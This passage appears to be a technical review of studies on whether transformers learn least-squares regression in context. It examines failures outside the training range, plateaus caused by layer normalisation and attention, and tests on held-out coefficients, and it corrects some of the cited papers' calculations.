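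Averaging the labels of the three nearest examples is an even cruder method, and it passes the same test. Naim and colleagues calculated its error as 0.03 at σ = 1 and 4.01 at σ = 10. Their 12-layer transformer has a far lower error at σ = 1, but at σ = 10 its error is 73.5, about 18 times that of the averaging method.

Passing the coefficient sweep therefore does not establish ICL₂. Kernel regression with radial similarity never estimates a slope or an intercept, yet its normalised error is the same at every coefficient width. It fails when the query moves far from the examples, because all the similarities approach zero and so does the prediction. A sweep must also widen the input distribution to detect this failure.

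The researchers also built a hybrid model that should pass the coefficient sweep. A transformer sees only the inputs and turns each into a list of features, and a built-in ridge regression then fits the labels to those features. The hybrid's MSE is 0.0007 at σ = 1 and 0.08 at σ = 10, but its normalised MSE is about 0.002 at both. It is less accurate than the ordinary transformer inside the training range, but it shows that a trained network can stay accurate at larger scales if its design forces predictions to grow with the labels.

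### Higher degrees and ten dimensions

Naim, Bolte and Asher repeated the coefficient sweep with a separate model for each polynomial degree from 1 to 6. The table gives the normalised MSE.

| Degree | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.00008 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
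| 4 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

Inside the training range, the model for degree 6 has about a hundred times the error of the model for lines. Outside it, the difference disappears or reverses. The 2025 version of the paper notes that this is the opposite of what least squares, or an approximation to it, should produce. Part of the reason may be that higher-degree polynomials take larger values. With coefficients and inputs between −1 and 1, a line reaches at most 2 and a polynomial of degree 6 at most 7, so the models for higher degrees were trained on a wider range of labels. The 2025 version also reports that going from 9.5 million to 38 million parameters brought no significant improvement.

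To see whether the failure was limited to functions of one variable, the researchers trained the same architecture on random neural networks with ten inputs, 100 hidden units and no bias terms. Each prompt contained up to 100 examples. The normalised MSE was 0.229 on the training distribution. It rose to 0.792 when they multiplied the outputs by 10, and to 0.768 when they instead drew the inputs from a range three times as wide.

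A network of this kind with no bias terms triples its output when its inputs triple. Tripling the input range therefore only tripled the labels, but it worsened the fit about as much as making the labels ten times larger, so large labels can't be the only problem. This test is less clear-cut than the one on lines, though, because an error of 0.229 inside the training range is far from a good fit.

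Another experiment with lines gives the simplest demonstration that the inputs themselves matter. The researchers trained a model on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0, which are no larger in magnitude. The predictions became much worse as soon as the inputs were negative. If the model had looked up the right slope and intercept and applied them to the query, the sign of the inputs would not have mattered.

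### Training on a wider range

If the limits come from the training distribution, training on a wider distribution should move them. Naim, Bolte and Asher trained four models that differed only in whether their training coefficients and inputs were drawn from U(−1, 1), U(−5, 5), U(−10, 10) or U(−100, 100). They tested all four on lines with inputs from U(−1, 1).

| Training distribution | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 7 | σ = 10 |
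|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U(−1, 1) | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 27.06 |
| U(−5, 5) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1.61 |
| U(−10, 10) | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| U(−100, 100) | 2,218 | 2,494 | 2,472 | 2,318 | 2,093 |

The model trained on U(−5, 5) is about a thousand times less accurate at σ = 1 than the one trained on U(−1, 1), but 17 times more accurate at σ = 10. Naim and colleagues had found the same pattern with normal distributions and described it as a dilemma between precision and range.

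The loss of precision is easier to explain when the errors are compared with the size of the training values. When coefficients and inputs all come from U(−c, c), the average squared value of the function is (c²/3)(c²/3 + 1). That is 0.44 for c = 1, 78 for c = 5, 1,144 for c = 10 and 11 million for c = 100. Dividing the errors at σ = 1 by these figures gives 0.00002 for the narrowest model and between 0.0001 and 0.0002 for the other three. The model trained on U(−100, 100) is useless for small lines, where its error is about 5,000 times that of the zero predictor. But an error of 2,218 is tiny compared with the average squared value in its training data, so training on squared error does little to reduce it further.

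Naim, Bolte and Asher are similarly cautious. They point out that the widest setting also greatly increases the scale and variance of the targets, and they do not treat its failure as evidence of an architectural limit. They conclude that a broader training range can delay the decline but does not by itself remove it.

The error of the model trained on U(−5, 5) seems to depend on the range of the coefficients, or on which values go with which inputs, as well as on the largest function value. In training, function values went up to 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. At σ = 10, with inputs between −1 and 1, no test value exceeds 20, so a model that only had trouble with values above 30 would do no worse there. Yet the error rises from 0.03 at σ = 5 to 1.61 at σ = 10. Function lookup still doesn't fit, since the best stored line would have an error of 5.56 at σ = 10.

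A model trained on a wider range sees fewer examples from each part of it, which might explain the loss of precision. Naim and colleagues tested this by training one model on U(−1, 1) for 100,000 steps and another on U(−5, 5) for 500,000. A fifth of the inputs from U(−5, 5) fall between −1 and 1, so both models saw about the same number of points there. The results "remained similar", and the researchers concluded that the proportion of training points in the test range matters, not their total number.

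The control is incomplete because it equalises the inputs but not the lines. A line belongs to the narrow range only if both its coefficients fall between −1 and 1, which is true of one in 25 lines from U(−5, 5). The second model therefore saw a fifth as many such lines as the first, despite training for five times as long. Matching the number of narrow-range lines would take 2.5 million steps, and even then the two models would see these lines with inputs from different ranges.

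### Robustness in 20 dimensions

Garg and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about their transformer for normally distributed data in 20 dimensions. They multiplied either the weight vector or all the inputs by a constant and measured the error after 40 examples. The error was 0.0006 at the original scale.

| Factor | Weight vector scaled | Inputs scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
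| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

They also changed the directions of the inputs while keeping their average squared length the same as in training.

- Inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace: the error was 0.0014 after 20 examples and 0.00057 after 40, about as good as on ordinary prompts.
- All example inputs in one orthant (every coordinate has a fixed sign) and the query usually in another: 0.062 after 20 examples and 0.004 after 40. A method that relied on nearby examples would have done much worse.
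- A skewed distribution, with the variance in the i-th direction proportional to 1/i²: the model matched least squares up to 10 examples, but then its error stopped falling.

Much of the disagreement about scaled coefficients arises because the study of lines by Naim and colleagues tested larger scales than Garg and colleagues did. Garg and colleagues stopped at a factor of 3, where the error was below 3 per cent of the zero predictor's. At σ = 3, the 12-layer model that Naim and colleagues trained on normally distributed data has an MSE of 0.3, or 1.6 per cent of the zero predictor's. The severe failures come at σ = 5 and beyond. Even in the range that Garg and colleagues tested, though, their model did not behave like least squares, since tripling the weight vector raised its error 46-fold.

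The shape of the training distribution matters too. A normal distribution is unbounded, so a model trained on one occasionally gets much larger values than usual. The model trained on U(−1, 1) is never trained on a value above 2, and its normalised error is already 0.15 at σ = 3.

The number of dimensions affects which inputs fall outside the training range. In one dimension, small inputs are common under a normal distribution. In 20 dimensions, the lengths of random inputs cluster around √20 ≈ 4.5, and a whole prompt of inputs a third as long practically never occurs in training. Inputs can therefore fall outside the training range by being too short, which may be why shrinking them did so much harm, even though it made every function value smaller. The same clustering makes the results for weight vectors more impressive, since a typical vector has a length of about 13 after tripling, while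 the longest of 32 million training vectors would have been around 9.

The error also depends on whether the examples are scaled along with the query. When Garg and colleagues scaled only the query, the error hardly increased for factors between 1/16 and 2. Scaling the examples as well makes the task harder for the transformer, even though least squares is exact in both cases.

### Linear attention and the limits of the comparison

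Theory gives a precise account of such differences for a single layer of linear attention, which multiplies the average of yᵢxᵢ over the prompt by a learned matrix. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that with long training prompts this matrix is approximately Λ⁻¹, where Λ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. If the test inputs have covariance Λ′, a long prompt with clean labels therefore leads to a prediction close to

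xᵀΛ⁻¹Λ′w

If Λ′ = Λ, the prediction equals w·x for every query and every weight vector, however large. It therefore stays correct when the experimenter changes the function, or changes the query without changing the context inputs. But if Λ is the identity matrix and the experimenter doubles all the inputs, Λ′ is four times the identity and the prediction is four times too large, or nine times too large if the experimenter triples them.

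The formula explains why a shift in the example inputs can be much more harmful than a shift in the coefficients. The model has stored Λ⁻¹ in its weights, whereas least squares calculates the corresponding matrix from each prompt. The model therefore clearly shows range dependence, even though it has stored none of its training functions. The transformer of Garg and colleagues has a milder form of the same weakness. Doubling its inputs gave an error of only 0.043, so it must adapt to the inputs to some extent.

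Naim and colleagues found that shifting the coefficients hurt their models, and suggested that their results differed from Zhang and colleagues' because the latter used linear attention and a special starting point for training. A later experiment makes it unlikely that linear attention alone explains the difference. When Naim, Bolte and Asher trained their 12-layer model with linear attention, its MSE was 0.000009 at σ = 1, 3.47 at σ = 5 and 29.71 at σ = 10, almost the same as with ordinary attention.

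The single layer tolerates large coefficients because its output is proportional to the labels, a property that deep networks generally lack. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) lists other differences between the models in theoretical work and standard transformers, including feed-forward layers, normalisation layers and attention restricted to earlier positions. Any of these could break the proportionality, so a proof about one linear layer doesn't establish how a full transformer behaves.

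Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, agree with Naim and colleagues after a series of out-of-distribution tests on linear regression. Cao and colleagues cite them for the finding that even mild shifts can make a transformer much less accurate. Cao and colleagues also report robustness to unusual input distributions, but this does not contradict that finding, because they trained a model on each distribution before testing it there. The results of Garg and colleagues are also consistent with the narrower claim that the transformer is not least squares. Their model carries over to many new prompts but not all, so it falls between ICL₁ and ICL₂.

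Training on more varied inputs helps, as training on more varied coefficients does. Zhang and colleagues found that large transformers handled shifted inputs better than the single linear layer did, especially after training on prompts with different input distributions. The linear layer still failed after such training. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports a similar improvement in 8 dimensions from drawing a new variance between 0 and 2 for every input coordinate in each training prompt. A transformer can build the variance into its weights, as the linear layer does, if it is the same in every prompt, but has to estimate it from the examples if it varies.

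## Why predictions level off outside the training range

Most of the error at large test widths comes from predictions that are too small in magnitude. When Naim and colleagues plotted their models' predictions for single lines, the predictions rose with the true values only between a minimum and a maximum, and levelled off beyond them. These limits are the boundary values.

The main example is f(x) = 9x, tested on a 12-layer model whose training coefficients and inputs all came from U(−5, 5). The largest possible function value in training was 30, which the test line reaches at x = 3.33. The model follows the line up to about that point, after which its predictions stay near 30. On the negative side, they level off near −30. At x = 4 the model therefore outputs about 30 instead of 36, even though 4 is within the range of training inputs.

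Part of the curve is accurate even though the target line's slope of 9 is nearly twice the largest slope in training. At x = 3 the target line has the value 27, but no training line exceeds 5 × 3 + 5 = 20 there. As in the coefficient sweep, function lookup can't explain this accuracy.

When the function values in the prompt go past the limit by more than a certain margin, which varies between models, the predictions stop being flat and take apparently random values between the two limits.

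### Memorised extremes and stored projections

Naim and colleagues conjectured that a model memorises the largest and smallest values it sees in training and uses them as limits. They chose uniform distributions to test this because the extremes are known exactly. The match with 30 is plausible, since about 17,000 of the 1.3 billion training values should exceed 29, and the largest should be about 29.96.

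The models trained on normally distributed data fit the conjecture less well. For f(x) = 10x, the 12-layer model levelled off at about ±13.7 and a smaller 6-layer model at about ±12. Both had the same training distribution, so if they had stored the maximum training value, their limits should have been nearly the same. The limits should also have been higher, because the tail of the distribution implies that the largest training value was about 19 and that a few hundred values exceeded 13.7. The limits seem to lie where training values become very rare rather than at the most extreme value.

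For predictions inside the limits, the researchers suggest that the model stores pairings of inputs with outputs, which they call "projections". Given a query, it finds a nearby stored input and uses its output as a first guess. Each example in the prompt then narrows down which pairings fit, and the model interpolates between those that remain. For the prompt 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.8, it might start from a stored sequence on the line 0.5x + 0.3. That line is 0.1 too high on both examples, so lowering its value at 0.8 from 0.7 to 0.6 gives the right answer.

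On this account, when the correct value is slightly above the limit, the nearest stored value is the limit, which would explain the plateau. Values much further out have no stored value nearby, and the output falls back towards zero. Naim and colleagues suggest that larger models do better because extra attention layers provide more memory for nearby sequences. But extra layers also allow more calculation steps, so the improvement isn't evidence for storage over a fitting procedure.

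### Averaging the nearest neighbours

Naim and colleagues rejected a simpler explanation, which they attribute to Olsson and colleagues, that the model averages the labels of the three examples nearest to the query. They tested it on f(x) = x with examples at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. For a query at 0.4, the model predicted 0.4123, while averaging the three nearest labels gives 0.2. (The paper gives 0.15, which is the average of all four labels.) When they added the example at 0.4 and queried 0.5, the model predicted 0.5237, while averaging gives 0.3.

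They also cite their table of errors, and describe the model's method as "clearly superior". The table supports this only near the training range:

| Test width σ | 12-layer transformer | Three nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 4.01 |

From σ = 3 onwards, averaging the labels has the lower error. The researchers were still right to reject it as a description of the model, partly because of what happens at large widths. If the model averaged labels, its predictions would have no fixed limit.

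### From attention to normalisation

The explanation changed over several versions of the paper on polynomials. Naim and Asher published the first in February 2025 and a later one, *Analyzing limits for in-context learning*, the same year.

In the early version, Naim and Asher attributed boundary values to attention, because predictions still levelled off in models that had attention layers but no normalisation, feed-forward layers or residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output). They reasoned about what happens when every input becomes 1,000 times larger. Attention multiplies pairs of vectors to get its scores, so the scores grow by a factor of a million, and softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one token. That token's contribution is itself 1,000 times larger, so the output should be large. Since it was not, they concluded that at least one of the learned matrices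 must be linear only over a limited range, which can't be right because multiplication by a fixed matrix is linear for inputs of any size.

*Analyzing limits for in-context learning* instead attributed the limits to layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors inside the network. Removing the feed-forward layers had left the limits in place, but a model without normalisation produced much larger outputs. Naim, Bolte and Asher reached the same conclusion in a workshop paper with the same title, and added that the failure to generalise has deeper architectural causes. The 2026 version keeps both explanations. Final normalisation puts a hard limit on the output, and attention may separately cause the errors that remain without normalisation.

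Without normalisation, predictions levelled off in one ablation but not in the other. Residual connections might explain the difference, because they carry the query's own value forward, and that value can grow. Without these connections, a query can affect the output only through attention, and a head that gives a large query very little weight can have a bounded output.

### How normalisation limits the output

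Layer normalisation takes a vector z, subtracts the mean of its coordinates, and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned shift:

LN(z) = γ ⊙ (z − mean(z)) / √(variance(z) + ε) + β

where ⊙ denotes multiplication coordinate by coordinate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For example, the vector (1, 1, 3, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so before the learned scale and shift it becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1). The vector (1000, 1000, 3000, 3000) becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1) as well. Any information contained only in the overall size of the vector is lost.

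The standard model normalises the query's final vector and then converts it into a prediction with a linear decoder. Naim, Bolte and Asher prove that this limits every prediction. With a linear decoder, the steps are:

1. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, a vector with d coordinates has length at most √d. For the standard width of 256, that is 16.
2. The learned scale and shift can bring the length to at most 16 × (largest |γ|) + ‖β‖.
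3. The decoder multiplies the result by a learned vector u and adds a constant c, so no prediction can exceed ‖u‖ × (16 × (largest |γ|) + ‖β‖) + |c| in size.

Training fixes all these quantities, so the limit is the same for every prompt. Every non-constant polynomial, including a line with a nonzero slope, eventually exceeds any limit. Therefore, no model of this design can achieve ICL₂ over an unbounded domain, however long it trains. The proof also works for RMSNorm, a variant that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, and the researchers observed boundary values in a transformer that uses it.

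The theorem doesn't explain why the model levels off near 30. It gives a ceiling that could be far above the values the model produces. The formula doesn't include the training range, and a network with random weights has such a ceiling too.

According to the workshop paper, predictions flatten as the query x grows because the vector entering the normalisation and its standard deviation both grow roughly in proportion to x, so their ratio approaches a constant vector. In GPT-2's design, this constant should not depend on the examples. Each layer receives a normalised copy of the query's vector and adds its result to the original, so the layers can add only a limited amount. The query's own embedding, x times a learned vector, is the only part that keeps growing. Once it dominates, normalisation returns the same vector for every large positive x, and the prediction is the same whether the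 examples came from a rising line or a falling one.

Measurements on a variant with nonlinear encoders and decoders are consistent with this. Naim, Bolte and Asher estimated the value that each model approaches for very large queries:

| Degree | Large positive queries | Large negative queries | Largest possible training value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.389 | 0.146 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.483 | 0.230 | 3 |
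| 4 | −1.134 | 2.035 | 5 |
| 5 | −2.385 | 1.681 | 6 |

All these values are well inside the training range, so they can't be memorised extremes. They come from a different situation than f(x) = 9x at x = 4, where the query is ordinary and only the correct answer is too large. The 2024 conjecture was about plateaus in this second situation, but the argument about very large queries explains only those in the first.

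### Changing or removing normalisation

If the model had learned a working least-squares procedure and normalisation were masking it, removing normalisation should make the model accurate at larger widths. Naim, Bolte and Asher switched normalisation off in a trained model and also trained new models without it, but neither change restored generalisation. The first test is hard to interpret on its own because the trained model's other weights had adapted to normalised vectors and may not work properly without them.

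Retraining avoids that problem. In the 2026 version, a model trained without normalisation on lines had an MSE of 0.63 at σ = 3 and 35.98 at σ = 10, compared with 0.62 and 27.06 for the standard model. The 2025 version reported a modest benefit from removing normalisation, with errors of 0.16 and 25.44 without it and 0.55 and 27.85 with it. Removal helped near the training range only in the 2025 version, and in both versions the error at σ = 10 was still more than half that of the zero predictor.

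The researchers also tried to raise the ceiling by changing the scale γ of the final normalisation. The table gives the MSE on lines for these and several other changes, which the following paragraphs explain.

| Change to the model | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27.06 |
| γ doubled at test | 0.73 | 1.50 | 17.18 |
| γ multiplied by 5 at test | 11.2 | 31.0 | 16.3 |
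| γ fixed at 2 during training | 0.000009 | 0.85 | 38.68 |
| Attention flattened at test, T = 2 | 0.0002 | 0.64 | 29.99 |
| Attention flattened at test, T = 20 | 0.15 | 2.10 | 37.32 |
| Trained with flatter attention | 0.000007 | 0.83 | 30.41 |
| Trained with sparsemax | 0.0001 | 0.68 | 32.93 |
| Trained with 1.5-entmax | 0.000004 | 0.76 | 28.06 |
| Trained with CosFormer attention | 0.000007 | 0.77 | 37.50 |
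| No attention or normalisation (set regressor) | 0.00007 | 2.27 | 41.92 |

Increasing γ after training lowers the error at σ = 10, mostly by stretching the predictions. The original predictions there were much too small, so stretching them brings them closer to the true values without improving the fit. If increasing γ by a factor k stretches the predictions in proportion, the error it introduces at σ = 1 should grow as (k − 1)². The measured errors for factors of 1.5, 2 and 5 are 0.18, 0.73 and 11.2, all close to 0.7(k − 1)². When the model trained with γ fixed at 2, the other weights could compensate, and the error at large widths was higher than before.

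The set regressor encodes each example separately, averages the results, and combines the average with the query. It has no attention or normalisation, so it has no ceiling of the kind in the theorem. It is accurate inside the training range, but at σ = 10 it is hardly better than predicting zero. A network can therefore fail outside the range without attention or normalisation, although either may still contribute to the failure in a transformer. The result suggests a more general cause, which is that training on a limited range leaves a flexible network's behaviour elsewhere largely undetermined.

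### Scaling the labels

Multiplying both coefficients of a line by α multiplies every label by α, so the label-scaling test applies the same shift as the coefficient sweep. The transformer's ratio r(α) falls well below 1, whereas it would stay close to 1 if the predictions scaled with the labels.

Predictions must level off if there is any ceiling on the model's output. For lines with coefficients and inputs from U(−1, 1), the average size of a function value is 5/9. If a model is accurate on these lines but can't output more than 2, the ratio r(α) can be at most 2 / (5α/9) = 3.6/α, or 0.36 at α = 10. A low ratio therefore shows that the predictions are not proportional to the labels, but not which part of the network is responsible.

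Predictions may level off because of how the labels are encoded, since a label of 10 produces an embedding far larger than any in training. To test this, Naim, Bolte and Asher divided the labels in each prompt by their own scale, then multiplied the prediction by that scale. This raised the error at σ = 1 from 0.000009 to 0.10 but lowered the error far outside the training range.

Forcing the predictions to be proportional should produce this pattern, with the error growing as 0.10σ². That gives 0.9 at σ = 3, worse than the standard model's 0.62, and 10 at σ = 10, better than the standard model's 27.06. Label size is therefore part of the problem. But the rescaled model still has over a fifth of the zero predictor's error at every width, so rescaling doesn't turn it into least squares.

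### Attention that concentrates on a few tokens

Softmax attention concentrates its weight on fewer tokens as its scores grow. For the scores 1, 1.02, 1.03, 1.05 and 1.1, the weights are all close to 0.2. If the scores are 100 times larger, the last token gets 99 per cent of the weight. Large values in a prompt could therefore leave most of the examples with almost no effect on the prediction.

Naim, Bolte and Asher measured how widely attention is spread using an effective context size, which equals n when attention is spread evenly over n tokens and 1 when it all goes to a single token. With the query drawn from a range of width 9, the effective size was only about 1.8, although a full prompt contains 81 tokens. In the 2024 study, attention in the last layer was almost uniform over most of the prompt.

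An effective size of 1.8 may still be enough to fit a line, even though two examples take up four tokens. In later layers, a token's vector can already combine information from many earlier tokens, so a model that concentrates on two tokens has not necessarily lost the information in the others. The measurement doesn't directly explain the coefficient sweep, because it was made by shifting the query with the coefficients fixed, while the sweep keeps queries between −1 and 1.

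Theory offers a mechanism for the levelling off under the query shift. Naim, Bolte and Asher analysed one attention layer without normalisation, biases or positional information. In this layer, the score between a query x and another token t is c·x·t, where c is a constant of the attention head, and the query's score with itself is c·x². If c is positive, a very large query attends almost entirely to itself, and the head returns x times a fixed vector. If c is negative and x is a large positive number, the head attends to the smallest number in the context, which doesn't grow with x. The output therefore grows at the same rate for every prompt of a given length. To follow a line, it would have to grow at the line's slope, which differs from prompt to prompt.

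The 2026 version proves this only for a single layer, whereas the workshop paper had extended a similar argument to any number of attention layers. The newer proof shows how a network without normalisation could have unbounded predictions and still fail, but not that a 12-layer network fails this way.

Experiments give little support to the idea that predictions level off mainly because attention weights become concentrated. The researchers divided a trained model's attention scores by a temperature T, which makes the weights more even when T is above 1. No such temperature usefully improved predictions for lines, and high temperatures damaged predictions inside the training range too. Training with flatter attention from the start did not help either. The researchers also replaced softmax with sparsemax and 1.5-entmax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero, and with CosFormer, which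 computes attention in a substantially different way. All these models were accurate at σ = 1 and failed at σ = 10, as did the model with linear attention, which has no softmax to concentrate the weights.

### What boundary values say about memorisation

Final normalisation puts a hard limit on predictions even before training, so the existence of this limit is not evidence of memorisation. The level at which predictions flatten in practice does depend on training, since models trained on wider ranges level off at larger values. The boundary values that Naim and colleagues took as a sign of memorisation therefore show only range dependence, meaning that the weights reflect the range of the training data.

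Models without normalisation also fail outside the training range, which is evidence against the idea that the standard model computes least squares but normalisation limits the size of its output. The standard model could still be using a fitting procedure that works only within a limited range. The evidence is also indirect, because the models retrained without normalisation may have learned a different procedure from the original.

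The theorem establishes that final normalisation bounds the output, and the training experiments show that changing the training range changes where accuracy breaks down. Concentrated attention, however, has so far only been shown to correlate with large errors, not to cause them. A direct test would be to take the attention weights from a prompt inside the training range, impose them on a matched prompt outside it, and check whether the prediction recovers.

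The idea that the model stores the extremes also rests on a correlation between the plateau and the largest training value. One could separate the effect of the maximum from that of the frequency of large values by training two models on distributions that both end at 30 but differ in how often they produce values above 20. If the models store the maximum, both should level off near 30. If the plateau depends on frequency, as the limits of 12 and 13.7 suggest, the model trained on fewer large values should level off earlier.

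## Testing on coefficients and combinations left out of training

When a coefficient sweep reaches a width of 5, 96 per cent of the test lines have a slope or intercept outside the training range, but many of their values are also larger than any in training. A model may fail on those values just because its predictions level off. Experimenters can instead choose which coefficients to leave out of training, so that a test function is new but its values are not unusually large.

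Such held-out functions can be new in four ways. Suppose that a model trains on lines with slopes and intercepts between −1 and 1.

- Outside the range: the test line has a slope of 1.7.
- In a gap inside the range: training omits slopes between 0.4 and 0.6, and the test line has a slope of 0.5.
- A new pairing: training includes lines with a slope of 0.5 and lines with an intercept of 0.2, but never 0.5x + 0.2.
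- An unseen form: the test function is a parabola.

Testing on a slope outside the training range, such as 1.7, can also push the function's values outside the range seen in training, and this alone could cause errors. The values can stay within that range when the test uses slopes from a gap inside the training range or new pairings of coefficients seen in training. Errors on these tests are therefore better evidence that the model is looking up functions memorised in training.

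### Why a newly drawn line is hardly new

The standard test uses new coefficients drawn from the training distribution. Because the coefficients are continuous, the chance of drawing exactly the same function twice is practically zero. Naim and colleagues similarly argue that whole training sequences are very unlikely to reappear in the test. This is a good argument against verbatim storage but a weak one against function lookup, since the training set usually contains a line very similar to the new one.

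With coefficients from U(−1, 1), the 32 million training lines are scattered over a square of side 2, at 8 million per unit of area. The distance from a new line to the nearest training line therefore averages

1 / (2√8,000,000) ≈ 0.0002

For the test line 0.5x + 0.2, training probably included a nearly identical line, such as 0.5001x + 0.1999. In 20 dimensions, however, even the nearest training vector is a poor match, so a newly drawn coefficient vector is a serious test of generalisation.

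### How many test functions are new

Naim and colleagues also test on coefficients outside the training range. They take a model trained on U(−1, 1), test it on 100 lines with standard normal coefficients, and state that on average 20 of these lines have coefficients the model has not seen. They argue that the model's performance would have degraded more if it relied only on memory. Naim and Asher repeat the argument for test coefficients from U(−2, 2), with 25 unseen functions out of 100.

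Both counts are too low if a function is new whenever at least one of its coefficients falls outside the training range of −1 to 1. A coefficient drawn from U(−2, 2) falls inside that range half the time, so both coefficients do for a quarter of the lines, which leaves 75 new lines out of 100. The figure of 25 is correct only if both coefficients must be new. A standard normal coefficient falls inside the range with probability 0.683, so both do with probability 0.683² = 0.466, which leaves 53 new lines.

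| Test coefficients | Unseen functions according to the paper | At least one new coefficient | Two new coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 20 | 53 | 10 |
| U(−2, 2) | 25 | 75 | 25 |

Naim and Asher also calculate how often the function value leaves the training range of −2 to 2, and arrive at nearly 20 per cent. The correct figure is 12.5 per cent. For a given value of ax, adding an intercept from U(−2, 2) takes the sum past 2 or −2 with probability |ax|/4, and |ax| averages 0.5. (Their integral doesn't cut off the density of ax at ±2, the largest values it can take.)

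These corrections help the argument, because there are more new functions and fewer extreme values than the researchers thought. But the argument depends on how much error a model would make by looking up memorised functions, and a count of new functions doesn't measure that. For example, a stored slope of 1 would do almost as well as the correct slope on a new function with a slope of 1.01. For the normally distributed test coefficients, with inputs between −1 and 1, the best line with coefficients in the training range has an MSE of about 0.20, compared with 1.33 for always predicting zero.

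### Similar averages from different mechanisms

The coefficient sweep compared the transformer with two imaginary models, one that always picks the best line from the training range and one that knows the true line but cannot output values beyond ±2. (The calculations for both are this report's own.)

For the model with limited output, the derivation there covered only σ = 2. To extend it to larger widths, take an input of size t. The value ax + b is then the sum of two independent uniform variables. Its density is flat in the middle and falls in a straight line to zero at σ(1 + t). Integrating the squared excess beyond ±2 gives

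[(σ(1 + t) − 2)⁴ − (σ(1 − t) − 2)⁴] / (24σ²t)

where σ(1 − t) − 2 counts as zero when it is negative. Averaging this over inputs gives the figures in the table.

| σ | Transformer | True line, output limited to ±2 | Best training line | Share of lookup that would match the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.042 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 1.19 | 52% |
| 5 | 4.29 | 3.47 | 5.69 | 75% |

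At σ = 2, the model with limited output matches the transformer almost exactly, so the transformer may be fitting the line correctly and then clipping the result. The last column describes a third imaginary model, which is perfect on some prompts and uses the best training line on the others. With the right share of prompts of each kind, it matches the transformer at every width. I don't find this mixture especially plausible, but I can't rule it out from the averages.

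The close match at σ = 2 is also partly luck. In a variant with nonlinear encoders and decoders, Naim, Bolte and Asher measured an MSE of 0.045, with a spread of 0.008 between test sets, so agreement to within 0.002 means little.

Some test lines better distinguish lookup from a limit on the model's output. With inputs between −1 and 1, the line 1.5x never goes beyond ±1.5, so a limit of ±2 causes no error, while the best training line, x, has an MSE of 0.5²/3 = 0.083. About a quarter of the test lines at σ = 2 also have at least one new coefficient but no value beyond ±2. On these lines, lookup would have an average MSE of 0.11 and the model with limited output would have an MSE of 0. Reporting the error on this quarter separately would require no new training runs.

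### A gap inside the training range

A gap has to be fairly wide before lookup fails noticeably. Suppose training omits slopes between −g and g, and the test lines have slopes from this gap. The distance to the nearer edge is uniform between 0 and g, so its square averages g²/3, and the MSE of the best training line is g²/9. With g = 0.009, this equals the transformer's usual error of 0.000009, so the test can't show whether the transformer is using lookup. With g = 0.1, lookup's error is 0.0011, over 100 times the transformer's.

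Naim, Bolte and Asher trained a model with a gap in its range of coefficients, but tested it on new inputs rather than new coefficients. In training, slopes and intercepts came from −1 to 0 and from 1 to 2, and inputs from 0 to 1. The researchers then tested the line 1.5x + 1.5 while gradually moving the inputs out of the training interval. Predictions were accurate on familiar inputs and failed abruptly on new ones. They suggest that the model mainly recognises sequences similar to its training data.

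However, both coefficients of the test line are in the training range. Only the inputs are new, so the experiment adds to the evidence that shifted inputs harm performance but doesn't test the gap. The function values have no gap, contrary to the paper's description, because the four combinations of intervals together cover everything from −2 to 4.

The line 0.5x + 0.5, with inputs between 0 and 1, falls in the gap, but a model could predict it perfectly by blending stored lines. The closest training lines, 1.25x and −0.25x + 1, each have an MSE of 0.0625, and their average is exactly 0.5x + 0.5. It is safer to draw test lines from the whole gap, and to compare the model with blends of training lines as well as with the best single one.

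Raventós and colleagues ran a test close to a gap test, using functions that lay between two training vectors. Their transformer passed after training on a long list of functions but not after training on a short one.

### Learning the parts of a line separately

Every line is the sum of a constant, b, and a line through the origin, ax. Naim, Bolte and Asher trained a model on these two kinds of function separately, never on their sum, and tested it on ordinary lines. With coefficients still between −1 and 1, its MSE was 0.11, compared with 0.000009 for the standard model.

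The model did no better than it could have done by lookup. The best constant for a line ax + b is b, which leaves an MSE of a²/3. The best line through the origin is ax, which leaves b². Always choosing the better of the two gives an average MSE of

1/9 − 1/(18√3) ≈ 0.079

which is lower than the model's 0.11. There is no sign here that the model combined what it had learned about slopes with what it had learned about intercepts.

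Training also did little to favour a method that would allow this. In training, the model could recognise a constant function by its equal labels, and otherwise divide any label by its input to get the slope. This shortcut fails on the worked prompt 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.8. The labels 0.3 and 0.5 differ, so the function isn't constant, and the ratios 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 differ, so it doesn't pass through the origin.

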